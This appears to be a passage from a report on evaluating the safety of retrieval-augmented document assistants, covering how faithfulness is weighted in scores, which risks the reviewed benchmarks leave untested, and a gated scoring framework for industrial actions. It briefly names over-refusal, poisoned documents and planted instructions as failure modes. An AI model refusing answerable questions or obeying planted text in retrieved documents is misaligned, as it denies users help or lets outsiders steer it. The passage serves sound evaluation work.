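Grounding, which Azad and colleagues call faithfulness, is worth 12 points. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 98% on it. If that fell to 50% and nothing else changed, the total would drop only from 88 to 82. A company that relies on the assistant for safety instructions would consider that fall in faithfulness a disaster, so it should look at the faithfulness figure separately.

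The strict full-credit rate may be more useful to such a company than the total. This is the share of answers with perfect correctness, completeness, faithfulness and citations, and it was 80% for Claude Fable 5. Most deductions were for omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations. In an answer about a solvent, the omitted exception could be the rule against using it near a flame.

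### How much of a pipeline's safety these scores cover

None of the six scores measures the safety of a complete RAG pipeline. The four model scores leave out retrieval, and the GEMS-RAG score has no component for harmful requests, private data or attacks. A company that relied on one of these scores would leave part of its pipeline's safety unmeasured. A score that covers the complete pipeline may exist outside these six.

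All four model scores cover harmful answers, one of the nine failure modes listed earlier. The GEMS-RAG score covers ungrounded answers. It also covers some over-refusal, because abstaining on an answerable question loses points. Contreras includes a policy on hate speech and bias, which partly covers unfair treatment. The privacy policy forbids revealing personal information about real people, but it applies the same rule regardless of who is asking, and the models had no document store to leak from. No score covers poisoned documents, planted instructions, access-right errors or denial of service.

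A company might average a model's safety score with a RAG system's quality score. The average would omit the effect of retrieval on harmful answers. That effect varied widely among models that An and colleagues had found equally safe without documents.

The GEMS-RAG evaluation is still a useful starting point, because it tests the whole system on fixed documents and includes questions whose answers are not in them. The company could keep this design, restrict the grounding measure to hazardous topics, and add tests for leaks, access rights and planted text. It would then have to decide how much, if at all, good retrieval should offset a leak. In most cases it should not, because finding the right passage makes an answer more useful but does not reduce the harm to a colleague whose file the assistant revealed.

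### Results without a single total

Misra and colleagues put safety checks before any total. A model's proposed action must pass five gates:

- T0: the record of the action is complete and valid.
- T1: the evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- T2: the model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision to a person.
- T3: the rules permit this action for this actor in this situation.
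- T4: the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action that fails any gate gets no score. For one that passes them all, the framework calculates

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅,

where s₁ to s₄ rate the quality of the action on T1 to T4, and s₅ rates its usefulness. Without the gates, an action with unacceptable consequences (s₄ = 0) could still score 0.70. The main result is the full list of outcomes, including every failed check. Misra and colleagues treat the total as secondary, because two systems with the same total can fail in different ways.

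Such gates could also help a document assistant. In the earlier RollClean example, the fully grounded but dangerous advice would fail T1 if the company's records showed that the manual page was out of date. Even if they didn't, a check on consequences could catch the combination of a flammable solvent and hot metal. The assistant could pass without guessing, because asking a supervisor counts as a valid action when the evidence is poor.

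Withholding the score when a proposal fails a gate can make averages over many actions misleading. Suppose 60 of one assistant's 100 proposals pass the gates and average 0.95, while 98 of another's 100 pass and average 0.85. The first assistant has the higher average because its 40 failures are left out. Counting failures as zero would reverse the order (0.57 against 0.83), but it would again let excellent proposals compensate for dangerous ones. The company should instead report the pass rate next to the average. Misra and colleagues likewise recommend reporting how many proposals fail at each gate.

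Their framework is a draft with two example plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and they report no results for any model. Engineers must first write down the hazards, procedures and permissions for each plant, and T4 may also require a simulation. For a document assistant, that much preparation would make sense only for answers that tell people to do something hazardous.

Ulurmak and Kurban keep results apart for a different reason. They argue that evaluators should report capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure by the developer separately because they are different kinds of evidence. Disclosure includes published safety reports and access for outside auditors. If a company averaged disclosure with an assistant's behaviour, a vendor could offset a low score for unsafe answers with a high score for disclosure.

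Even separate figures can be compared only if they come from comparable tests. In the sources that Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed, developers of leading models used different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges, and no common set of safety tests covered all the models. A company that assembles its own profile from published figures should therefore record the attacks, number of attempts and judge used for each figure, and rerun the tests itself where these differ.
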